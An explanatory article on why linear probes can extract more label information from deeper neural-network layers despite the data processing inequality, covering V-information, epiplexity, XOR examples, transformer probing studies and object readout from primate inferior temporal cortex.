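# Information and linear accessibility across the layers of a neural network

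## Mutual information, the data processing inequality and linear probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a layer computed only from the previous layer's numbers cannot hold more information about the input, or about any property of the input, than those numbers held. When researchers train a simple classifier on each layer in turn to detect a property, such as whether a photograph shows a lion, it often does better on the deeper layers. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what could be recovered from a layer with unlimited computing power, whereas a simple classifier can perform only very limited computation. *Understanding intermediate layers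 using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed such classifiers as a general tool and remarked that the two facts look at first like a contradiction.

X is the input and Y is the label, the property of interest (lion or no lion). A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and the representation H_k consists of all the activations at layer k.

### Entropy and mutual information

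Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

in bits. (The letter does double duty in this field: H with brackets is an entropy, H with a subscript is a representation.) A fair yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Entropy also has a practical meaning, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall: it is a lower bound on the average length of the code needed to send the outcome to somebody else.

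Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something. Write H(Y|H_k) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for a reader who has the representation H_k. Then

I(Y;H_k) = H(Y) − H(Y|H_k).

The quantity is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose the input is one of four equally likely photographs: a lion in grass, a lion on rock, empty grass or empty rock. The input has 2 bits of entropy, and the label, lion or no lion, has 1 bit. If a layer gives the two lion photographs identical activations and keeps the other two distinct, its representation has three possible values, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The photograph determines the activations, so I(X;H_k) equals this entropy, 1.5 bits. The activations still determine the label, so I(Y;H_k) is 1 bit. If the layer instead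 merges the lion in grass with the empty grass, I(X;H_k) is again 1.5 bits. But the merged value occurs half the time and leaves both labels equally likely, so H(Y|H_k) is half a bit and I(Y;H_k) falls to half a bit.

So there are two quantities to keep apart, the input information I(X;H_k) and the label information I(Y;H_k). A layer can discard a good deal of the first at no cost to the second, and a sensible classifier ought to, since the difference between grass and rock is of no use in finding lions. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) writes out a separate chain of inequalities for each:

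H(X) ≥ I(X;H_1) ≥ I(X;H_2) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Y;H_1) ≥ I(Y;H_2) ≥ …

A classifier trained to predict Y from a layer provides evidence about the second chain but does not directly measure the first. Evidence that a network has discarded detail about its input does not by itself show that it has lost information about the label.

### The data processing inequality

The general theorem applies to any Markov chain Y → H_k → H_{k+1}, meaning that H_{k+1} depends on Y only through H_k. A network layer meets this condition because H_k determines H_{k+1}, so once H_k is known, H_{k+1} provides no further information about Y. The condition also holds when the layer contains random noise, provided the noise is independent of Y given H_k.

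The proof needs one tool, the chain rule, by which the information that two variables give together equals what the first gives plus what the second adds once the first is known. Lecture notes from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, apply it to the same quantity in both orders. In the notation used here:

I(Y; H_k, H_{k+1}) = I(Y;H_k) + I(Y;H_{k+1} | H_k)

I(Y; H_k, H_{k+1}) = I(Y;H_{k+1}) + I(Y;H_k | H_{k+1})

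The last term of the first line is zero, because the deeper layer adds nothing for a reader who already has the shallower one. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(Y;H_k) = I(Y;H_{k+1}) + I(Y;H_k | H_{k+1}),

and since the final term cannot be negative, I(Y;H_k) ≥ I(Y;H_{k+1}). Putting X in place of Y gives the same result for input information.

The proof also gives the size of the loss, I(Y;H_k | H_{k+1}), which is the information about Y that the earlier layer adds when the later one is already known. Equality holds exactly when this term is zero. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) state the equivalent condition that the three variables also form a Markov chain in the order Y → H_{k+1} → H_k.

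Equality holds, for example, when a layer is injective, meaning it never maps two different inputs to the same output. A decoder with unlimited computing power can invert such a layer, so the layer preserves all the information about both the input and the label. It may still greatly distort the activation space, which affects any decoder that cannot invert it.

The other way is to discard only what is irrelevant to Y. Statisticians call the result a sufficient statistic, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines as a function of the data for which the inequality holds with equality. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a numerical example. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin shows A 80% of the time and the other 20%. After the tosses AAB, the probability that the coin is the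 one favouring A is 0.8, and the probability that the next toss is A is 0.68. The sequences ABA and BAA give the same probabilities, because only the number of As minus the number of Bs matters. A layer that kept this difference and discarded the order of the tosses would lose information about the input but none about the next toss.

Neither mutual information nor the data processing inequality accounts for the computation needed to extract information. Finzi and colleagues attribute the apparent paradox to this omission, because Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a deterministic computation can never produce new information.

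### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a deliberately weak reader. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs many labelled inputs through it, records the activations h at layer k, and fits a classifier of the form

q(y|h) = softmax(Wh + b).

Fitting can change only the matrix W and the vector b. Wh + b gives each label a score that is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. With two labels, the probe divides the space of activations along a flat boundary, with "lion" on one side and "no lion" on the other. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without influencing the network.

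The fitting minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(y|h) over the data, where y is the true label. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 pays 1 bit for that example, and one that gives it 1/8 pays 3 bits. The link to mutual information comes from splitting the expected cross-entropy in two, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, do:

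cross-entropy = H(Y|H_k) + probe error.

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect reader of the layer. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities of the labels, given the activations, to the probabilities that the probe assigns. This divergence measures the extra cost of using the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

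H(Y) − cross-entropy = I(Y;H_k) − probe error ≤ I(Y;H_k).

The entropy of the label minus the probe's expected cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information between the layer's representation and the label. A good score therefore proves that the representation contains information about the label, but a bad score is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the probe may have failed to extract it.

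Chedid takes the split one step further back and separates what the representation has lost from what the final predictor gets wrong. Suppose two equally likely inputs call for opposite predictions, one giving the first of two outcomes a probability of 0.9 and the other a probability of 0.1, and suppose a layer sends both to the same activations. Even a perfect reader must now answer 50–50, which costs an extra 0.53 bits on average. If the predictor answers 60–40 instead, it adds about 0.03 bits of its own. Training the predictor better can remove the 0.03 bits, and nothing done after that layer can remove the 0.53. (The lower bound comes out slightly negative here, at −0.03 bits, while the true label information is zero. It is still a valid bound, just an uninformative one.)

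The apparent contradiction disappears because the two parts of the cross-entropy can move in opposite directions with depth. The first part, H(Y|H_k), can only stay the same or grow, while the probe error can shrink. With invented figures for a label of 1 bit, an early layer might leave 0.05 bits of real uncertainty and 0.70 bits of probe error, and a late layer 0.10 and 0.20. Label information then drops from 0.95 to 0.90 bits, while the probe's lower bound on it rises from 0.25 to 0.70. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, likewise describe such a rise as the remaining information becoming easier for a linear probe to pick up, not as lost information coming back. The quantity that rises, the probe's lower bound, is called linear accessibility. It is a special case of V-information, the information that predictors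 from a given family V can use.

The bound holds for the expected cross-entropy on fresh data. A probe with very many inputs can memorise the labels it was fitted on and drive its loss on them towards zero whatever the layer contains, so researchers score probes on held-out examples, though a finite test set still gives only an estimate. Many studies report accuracy, the share of correct answers, instead of cross-entropy. Accuracy also yields a lower bound through Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when a guess is usually right. For two equally likely labels, 90% accuracy guarantees at least 0.53 bits of label information. Cross-entropy can give a much weaker bound for the same probe. If the probe is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99.9% probability to its answer, its cross-entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, which puts the bound close to zero. Choi and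 colleagues prefer cross-entropy on theoretical grounds, but accuracy gives the stronger bound for an overconfident probe like this one.

### Where the inequality does not apply

The proof compares complete representations, each of which the network computes only from the previous one. People often overlook this condition. Many probes read only part of a layer, and the label information in that part can increase from one layer to the next.

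Nearly all language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector of activations for each token at every layer. In the embedding layer, each vector encodes its token and that token's position in the text. Later layers contain attention, which adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other positions.

Pimentel and colleagues show why context matters with the word "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "people love music". Suppose that it is a noun half the time and that its position in the sentence gives no hint. Its vector at the embedding layer then contains 0 bits about its part of speech, because the vector is the same in both cases. The embedding vectors of the whole sentence together contain the full 1 bit. After attention brings in the neighbouring words, the vector at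 the position of "love" can contain that bit too. The mutual information at that position, which does not depend on how powerful the probe is, has then risen from 0 to 1 bit, but the total across all positions has not risen. Chedid makes the same distinction for next-token prediction.

Two details limit this exception. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "love" in "love is blind" never receives information from "is blind" at any layer, so the missing information is available only at later positions. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, a position may gain all the missing information in one layer. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vector at any position, which they consider mild because the possible vectors vastly outnumber the possible sentences. If this already holds after the first attention layer, a single vector identifies its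 whole sentence from that layer on. Information about the label at that position is then already at its maximum, and any later improvement in a probe is a gain in accessibility rather than in information.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tried to measure how the information at single positions changes across layers. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the token at its position. In a model trained to fill in masked words, this information fell through the lower layers and then rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues point out that the information in a whole layer could not rise again like this, and suggest that the extra information came from other tokens in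 the context. There is some doubt about this, because the estimate would also rise if vectors for the same token merely bunched together more tightly. Their other measurement is stronger evidence. At positions where a random token had replaced the original one, the embedding vector could hold practically nothing about the original, but information about the original grew with depth and can only have come from other positions.

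The mixing between tokens behind such gains is considerable. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position. In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own vector. By the sixth layer, some other token contributed more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

Image networks raise the same problem in a less obvious form. The early layers of a large image classifier can have millions of activations, too many for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes for one network, Inception v3, on a random subset of the activations. For another, ResNet-50, they averaged each feature over all positions in the image. This reduces an early ResNet-50 layer from 200,704 numbers to 256, and the last ones from 100,352 to 2,048, so the deeper probes receive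 more features. Averaging also discards spatial arrangement. If an early layer detects vertical and horizontal edges, its averages record how many of each there are but not whether they meet. If a later layer combines those edges into corners, its averages record how many corners there are. The averaged features of the later layer can therefore hold more label information than those of the earlier one. But averages and subsets are still computed from a full layer, which is itself computed from the input, so none of them can hold more label information than the input does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses this limit as a ceiling when interpreting probe scores.

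The condition can also fail when information bypasses the layer. Many networks compute x + r(x), where x is the previous state and r(x) is a correction. The sum is a full representation, but r(x) alone is not, because x bypasses it. Some networks also take in outside information at every layer. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) studied models that generate human movement from a written description, and one of them, MotionDiffuse, passes the description into every layer. Information about the outcome can enter with the description, so the inequality holds there only if one counts the text as part of each layer's state.

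A researcher can test how much such omissions matter in a given experiment. Ghorbani's probes on a second program, MDM, took one frame of movement at a time and left out the token that carries the description, so strictly speaking the inequality did not apply to them. When Ghorbani added the missing token to the probes' input on one version of MDM, their scores for balance, flight and floating rose by at most 0.004, on scales where 1 is perfect.

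## Exclusive-or and encrypted text: information that is present but hard to use

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If a label is the XOR of two bits, a representation consisting of those bits contains everything about the label, but a linear probe extracts nothing about it. This is the smallest example of such a representation, and it is simple enough to work out by hand at every layer.

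### The exclusive-or calculation

Let the input X consist of two independent fair bits, x1 and x2, and let the label Y be their XOR. Y is 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), so the two labels are equally likely. The input determines the label, so the label information is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label.

With two labels, a logistic probe gives each input a score, w1x1 + w2x2 + b, and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. For any weights, the scores of (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the scores of (0,1) and (1,0), namely w1 + w2 + 2b, so the probe can't give low scores to both inputs in one pair and high scores to both in the other, as separating the labels would require. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so replacing all four scores with their average never raises the loss. Since half of the inputs have the label 1, the best shared score is 0,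 which gives a probability of one half. The best logistic probe therefore has weights of zero and a loss of 1 bit, so it extracts 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A linear rule can still get three of the four inputs right: answer 1 whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 1/2. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that no straight line gets all four right. A logistic probe with weights of 2 and a bias of −1 follows this rule, but it gives the correct label a probability of only 73% on three inputs and 5% on (1,1). Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. By Fano's inequality, its 75% accuracy still guarantees at least 0.19 bits of information about the label, whereas the cross-entropy of even the best logistic probe guarantees none.

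Now add a hidden layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use one with two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with 0. The input (0,0) maps to (0,0), both (0,1) and (1,0) map to (1,0), and (1,1) maps to (2,1). The label is now a weighted sum of the activations, Y = h1 − 2h2. The layer's three values have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the input information has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5, while the label information is still 1 bit. A probe with the score 10(h1 − 2h2 − 1/2) has a loss of 0.01 bits, and larger multipliers bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so linear accessibility has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

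Merging (0,1) and (1,0) is neither sufficient nor necessary for making the classes easy to separate, though Jurafsky and Martin credit it with doing so. The unit h1 alone merges these inputs, but it puts them at 1, between the other two at 0 and 2, and a logistic probe on h1 still extracts 0 bits. A layer that outputs x1, x2 and the product x1x2 merges nothing and keeps both bits of input information, yet Y = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 is a weighted sum of its activations. In both successful layers, a nonlinear term moves (1,1) off the line or plane that contains the other inputs.

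A final layer outputs Y but flips the value at random 5% of the time. The flips leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the label information falls to 0.71 bits. A logistic probe can extract all of it. A bias of −2.94 gives a probability of 5% when the output is 0, and a weight of 5.89 raises this to 95% when the output is 1.

| Representation | Input information (bits) | Label information (bits) | Linear accessibility (bits) | Best accuracy of a linear rule |
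|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input (x1, x2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Hidden layer (h1, h2) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Y with 5% of values flipped | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 95% |

The figures in the first two columns never increase, as the data processing inequality requires. From the raw input to the last layer, the label information drops by 0.29 bits and linear accessibility rises by 0.71.

### V-information

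Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, generalised this kind of calculation from linear probes to any restricted reader. Their starting point is a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f takes either an observation h or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every label. In the notation used here, the definitions are

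H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves,

H_V(Y|H_k) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](y) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(H_k→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|H_k).

The first two quantities are V-entropies, and their difference is the V-information, I_V. "Lowest" strictly means the infimum, because predictors may approach the best loss without any of them reaching it, as on the hidden layer above. When V is the family of logistic probes, I_V is the linear accessibility in the table.

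Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output a particular distribution, V must also contain a predictor that outputs it for every input, including the empty one. Logistic probes meet the condition because their weights can be zero. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, since a reader who gains nothing from an observation can ignore it. If a reader had to use the probe with weights of 2 and a bias of −1 on the XOR inputs, but could guess 50–50 without them, the V-information would be −0.44 bits.

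A larger family has lower or equal V-entropies. If V can also match the overall frequencies of the labels, then H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y), and the V-information cannot exceed the mutual information. Logistic probes can match these frequencies through the bias b. For families that cannot match them, the V-information can exceed the mutual information. For example, if every predictor in a family always puts 99% on one of two equally likely labels, the family's best loss is 3.33 bits without an observation and 0.01 bits with an observation that reveals the label. The family therefore has 3.3 bits of V-information about a label with only 1 bit of entropy.

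The difference between H_V(Y|H_k) and the true conditional entropy is the probe error of the best predictor in V. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this the V-entropy gap and notes that a rise in true entropy need not raise the V-entropy, because the gap may shrink by more. At the last XOR layer, for example, the true uncertainty about the label is 0.29 bits higher than at the raw input, but the gap for logistic probes falls from 1 bit to 0.

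Some familiar statistics are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is mutual information. If V contains the predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width centred on a linear function of the observation, V-information is R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the share of that variance that the best linear regression explains. (This holds for a numerical Y and a curve with variance 1/2, for which the negative natural logarithm of the density is the squared error plus a constant.) For XOR, R² is 0 on the raw input, 1 on the hidden layer and 0.81 after the random flips. The variance of Y is 1/4, so the V-information is 0, 0.25 and about 0.20. These figures aren't comparable with the bits in the table, but they rise and fall in the same way.

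Mutual information is very hard to estimate from samples when a representation has many dimensions. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, and that the variance of another grows exponentially with the true value. V-information comes with a guarantee. If the logarithm of every probability that V can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples differs from the true value by at most

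4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise in a sample of N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee can be loose. With 10,000 examples, B = 5 bits and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.24 bits. The guarantee doesn't cover logistic probes with unlimited weights, because they can output probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so a researcher who wants the guarantee has to cap the weights.

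The definition refers to the best predictor in V, which training may not find. This is a small worry for logistic probes because the fitting problem is convex. For large networks, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training is not guaranteed to reach the best predictor, so researchers have to assume that the trained model is close to it. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) estimated V-information by training models and measuring their loss on held-out data. With T5-base, a mid-sized language model, they estimated 0.969 bits in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. When they masked every word that the two sentences did not share, 0.289 bits remained.

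### Encrypted text and the "violation" of the inequality

XOR is also used for encryption in the one-time pad, where the sender combines each message bit with a random key bit. Let x1 be the encrypted bit, x2 the key bit, and Y the original message bit. On its own, x1 provides 0 bits of information about Y, and no amount of computing will change that. Adding x2 provides the full bit, but recovering Y requires combining x1 and x2 in a way that a linear probe cannot.

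Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, an encryption scheme with a public key and a private key for decryption. The public key determines the private one, but computing the private key from it is infeasible in practice. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing models, the V-information of the encrypted text is close to zero and that of the plain text is much higher. Decryption makes the information more usable without adding anything that the encrypted text and the public key did not already determine.

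Xu and colleagues describe this as happening "in violation of the data processing inequality". Frey and Ethayarajh also describe a violation, using an example where decrypting an English sentence makes it possible to translate the sentence into French. Zhang and colleagues argue that the inequality still holds, because a feature computed from the input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. In a blog post, lydianottingham also argues that such challenges to the inequality miss the point. The disagreement is mostly about words, since mutual information does not increase in any of these examples and V-information is a different quantity.

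*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves a version of the data-processing inequality for any measure of loss, provided that the set of possible answers is finite. Once the original data are known, the processed data add nothing about Y, so a reader who picks the best answer for each value of the original data does at least as well as any rule that uses only the processed data. This step assumes that the reader may use any rule, and it can fail when the reader is limited to a restricted family, such as linear rules. When the processing is a deterministic function t, a reader of the original data can match a rule g by applying t and then g, but a restricted family may not contain that combination. In the XOR example, g is linear in h1 and h2, but the combination of the ReLU layer and g is not linear in x1 and x2.

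V-information cannot rise through a layer if, for every rule in V, V also contains the combination of the layer followed by that rule. A linear function of a linear function is linear, so a linear layer can never increase linear accessibility. Any increase has to come from a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU in h2. Finzi and colleagues remark that Xu and colleagues never explicitly prove that V-information can violate the data processing inequality. The XOR example proves that it can, since linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

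Xu and colleagues also tested the difference on short, generated videos of two handwritten digits moving according to deterministic rules. They point out that every pair of frames in these videos has the same mutual information, so an unlimited reader has no basis for telling neighbouring frames from distant ones. They then computed the V-information between pairs of frames, using PixelCNN++, a network that predicts images pixel by pixel, for V. From this they recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. The estimates became more irregular at larger distances, which they attribute to overfitting.

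### Information that deterministic computation creates

V-information takes a label as given. Finzi and colleagues dropped the label and limited computing time instead. They consider a random data set D and every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data sets, and sample from them, within T steps. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. At the minimum, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a reader with this time limit can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that reader.

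Shannon entropy cannot increase under a deterministic function. Time-bounded entropy can, and Finzi and colleagues prove it for pseudorandom generators. These are deterministic programs that stretch a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from truly random ones, except with a negligible advantage ε. For a reader restricted to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of the output exceeds that of the seed by more than

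n − k − nε − c,

where c is a constant. A 256-bit seed stretched to a million bits still has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but to such a reader the output looks like almost a million bits of randomness. (The result depends on the existence of pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers conjecture but have not proved.) This new information is useless for learning, since the epiplexity of the output stays close to a constant.

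The evidence that computation can create learnable structure comes from experiments by Finzi and colleagues on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that update at every step by a fixed rule based on the cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The three programs are about equally short and took the same amount of computing to run, but the results differed. Rule 15 is simple and periodic, and the models soon predicted it almost perfectly, which gave low epiplexity (learnable structure) and low time-bounded entropy (randomness). On rule 30 the models made no progress, so the output looked entirely random. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the measurements showed both randomness and a good deal of structure.

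Mutual information is symmetric, so a function's output contains as much information about its input as the input contains about the output. Finzi and colleagues trained models on eight steps of rule 30. The models predicted the output from the input as well as is theoretically possible, but when they predicted the input from the output, their loss stayed above the Shannon entropy. They failed to extract some of the information about the input that was present in the output.

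Like V-entropy, time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to a limited predictor. Epiplexity has no counterpart in the work of Xu and colleagues, because V-information does not count the predictor's length. Finzi and colleagues also object that V-entropy limits only what a predictor may do once somebody has found it, and ignores the computation needed to find it. Their practical estimates set a single limit on the total computation for training and using the predictor.

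The XOR of many bits, known as parity, shows why the difficulty of learning a predictor can matter. If Y is the parity of an unknown selection of the input bits, a predictor that already contains the selection is trivial to run, but finding the selection from examples may be hard. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Raz that any learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits needs exponentially many random examples. If a family V contains all parities, the input carries the full bit of V-information about Y from the start, whether or not anybody could learn which parity to use.

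For the two-bit XOR, the measure of Finzi and colleagues would barely differ between the raw input and the hidden layer, because a program that computes XOR is very short and runs within even a strict time limit. Similarly, a reader with enough time to run a deep network's layers could run them on the raw input, so a deeper layer can save that reader only computing time and program length. The program may be long, since it includes the network's weights. Finzi and colleagues prove a related bound for reversible transformations. Given the extra time needed to undo such a transformation, it can raise the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most the length of the program that undoes it, plus a constant.

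Epiplexity is harder to measure than V-information. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the trained networks. Their quick method uses the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. They acknowledge that it isn't rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be a bound. Their more careful method encodes a second network that learns from the first. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank data sets alike. Later work has used epiplexity mainly to select training data, as in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally provides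 a signal that takes little compute and can train representations directly.

### Does the result depend on the choice of V?

The same network can produce a rising, flat or falling curve of extracted information across its layers, depending on the probe. For XOR, a logistic probe extracts 0, 1 and 0.71 bits from the three representations in the table. If the probe also receives the products of pairs of activations as inputs, it extracts 1, 1 and 0.71 bits, and the hidden layer's advantage disappears. A probe that divides the raw input with a straight-line threshold and can assign any probability to each side extracts 0.31 bits from it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a family containing only constant predictors gains nothing from any observation.

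The dependence also matters in practice to designers of "fair" representations, who sometimes train features so that an adversary network cannot predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from them. Xu and colleagues trained features against one family of networks and then tried to predict the attribute with other families, on three data sets common in this field. The family used in training usually predicted the attribute poorly, and other families predicted it better.

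Frey and Ethayarajh fitted a language model to predict, from the text of a product listing on Etsy, an online marketplace, whether an AI agent would select the product. The V-information for the model was 0.143 bits higher in listings written after the release of ChatGPT than in earlier ones, while a human study found little or no change in the information people could use. Unlike an encrypted text and its decrypted version, the earlier and later listings have different content, so the mutual information may also have changed.

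V-information is still not arbitrary, provided that the family stays fixed and the researcher states it. Frey and Ethayarajh likewise require V, the input and the label to stay the same when comparing transformations of the input. Comparing a linear probe on one layer with a more complex probe on another would mix a change in the representation with a change in the probe. Even with a fixed family, V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one a system uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes two systems that both have one full bit of V-information, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time.

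The structure of the network gives another reason to prefer linear probes. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural classifier as a series of layers that build features, followed by logistic regression on the last layer's features. A linear probe on the last hidden layer therefore has the same form as the network's next step, and linear accessibility measures how much that step could extract. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, since several nonlinear steps may follow. For example, the raw XOR input has a linear accessibility of zero, but a network with two hidden units computes its label without error.

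## Object recognition in the primate visual system

Neuroscientists encountered the same puzzle in the brain before machine-learning researchers encountered it in artificial networks. Primates recognise objects with the ventral visual stream, a series of areas along the back and side of the brain. Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to visual areas V1, V2 and V4, and then to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Everything the brain learns about an image from one glance must pass through the retina's output neurons, about a million ganglion cells. Yet an object's identity is much easier to read from IT than from these cells. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, point out that the stream cannot create information, only reformat it so that a weighted sum of neural responses is enough to identify the object.

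### Untangling object manifolds

In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) treat the response of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A face seen in one pose, at one size and in one light produces one point. As the face turns, moves or passes into shadow, the point travels over a curved surface. The set of all responses that an object can cause is called its object manifold. On this account, a brain area represents objects well if a flat boundary can separate one object's manifold from the others.

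To show why identity is hard to read out linearly from the retinal image, DiCarlo and Cox generated 120-by-120-pixel images of two model faces with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The images of each face form a manifold in a space of 14,400 dimensions. In a three-dimensional projection of that space, the two manifolds look like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The manifolds never cross, so each image still determines whose face it is, but a linear classifier cannot easily use that information, much as with the raw inputs to XOR. The projection illustrates the problem but does not prove it, since DiCarlo and Cox warn that manifolds that look inseparable in one projection may be separable in another.

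Sometimes the retinal image lacks the information needed to identify an object. An object that is mostly hidden or seen from an extreme angle can produce the same image as a different object. The two objects' manifolds then touch, and the viewer can choose between them only by using prior assumptions about which is more likely.

Manifolds can be made separable by collapsing them or by flattening them. In the textbook picture, an IT neuron responds to its preferred object whatever the object's position or size. A population of such neurons would collapse each manifold to a single point, which makes identity easy to read but discards pose, position and size. DiCarlo and Cox favour flattening the manifolds while keeping them apart. They simulated 500 neurons that each preferred one of the two faces to some degree and, like real IT neurons, tolerated only limited changes in view. The two manifolds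 became smooth, separate and aligned sheets, from which a linear reader could obtain both the face and its pose. A simulated population of 500 V1 neurons left the manifolds tangled. DiCarlo and Cox set the tuning of the IT-like neurons by hand, so the simulation shows that such a population would make face and pose linearly readable, but not how the brain produces these responses from an image.

### Reading objects from IT

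In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) tested whether a linear classifier could read object identity from real neurons. They recorded from more than 300 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys, which only had to keep their eyes still while 77 greyscale pictures appeared. The pictures fell into eight groups, including vehicles, foods, human faces and monkey faces. The classifier received the spike counts from 100 to 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared, and they scored it on presentations they had not used for training.

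With 256 sites, the classifier identified the correct group 94% of the time (chance was 12.5%) and the correct picture 72% of the time (chance was 1.3%). With 100 sites, the accuracies were 81% and 49%. By Fano's inequality, 72% accuracy on 77 equally frequent pictures implies at least about 3.7 bits of information about the picture's identity, out of a possible 6.3. With more than 64 sites, more complex classifiers did no better than linear ones. This suggests that the probe error is small, though only relative to the classifiers that were tested.

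A classifier could be accurate on familiar pictures even if the object manifolds were tangled, so Hung and colleagues ran a more informative test with changed views. At 71 further sites, they trained the classifier on each object at one size in the centre of gaze, then tested it with the object at half or double the size, or shifted by 2 or 4 degrees. Accuracy fell by less than 10%. The same population also carried coarse information about the object's size and position, which fits flattening of the manifolds better than collapse.

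DiCarlo and Cox report that the same classifiers fail on a simulated V1 population of equal size. The comparison therefore depends on how well the simulation captures V1.

### IT compared with V4

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase*, measured how well populations of neurons in V4 and in IT, a deeper area, distinguished between images. The two areas encoded natural images with similar fidelity, but IT was better at telling objects apart across changes in position, size and background. IT was also much more sensitive than V4 to a controlled scrambling of the images, a sign that its neurons respond to combinations of features and not just to individual features.

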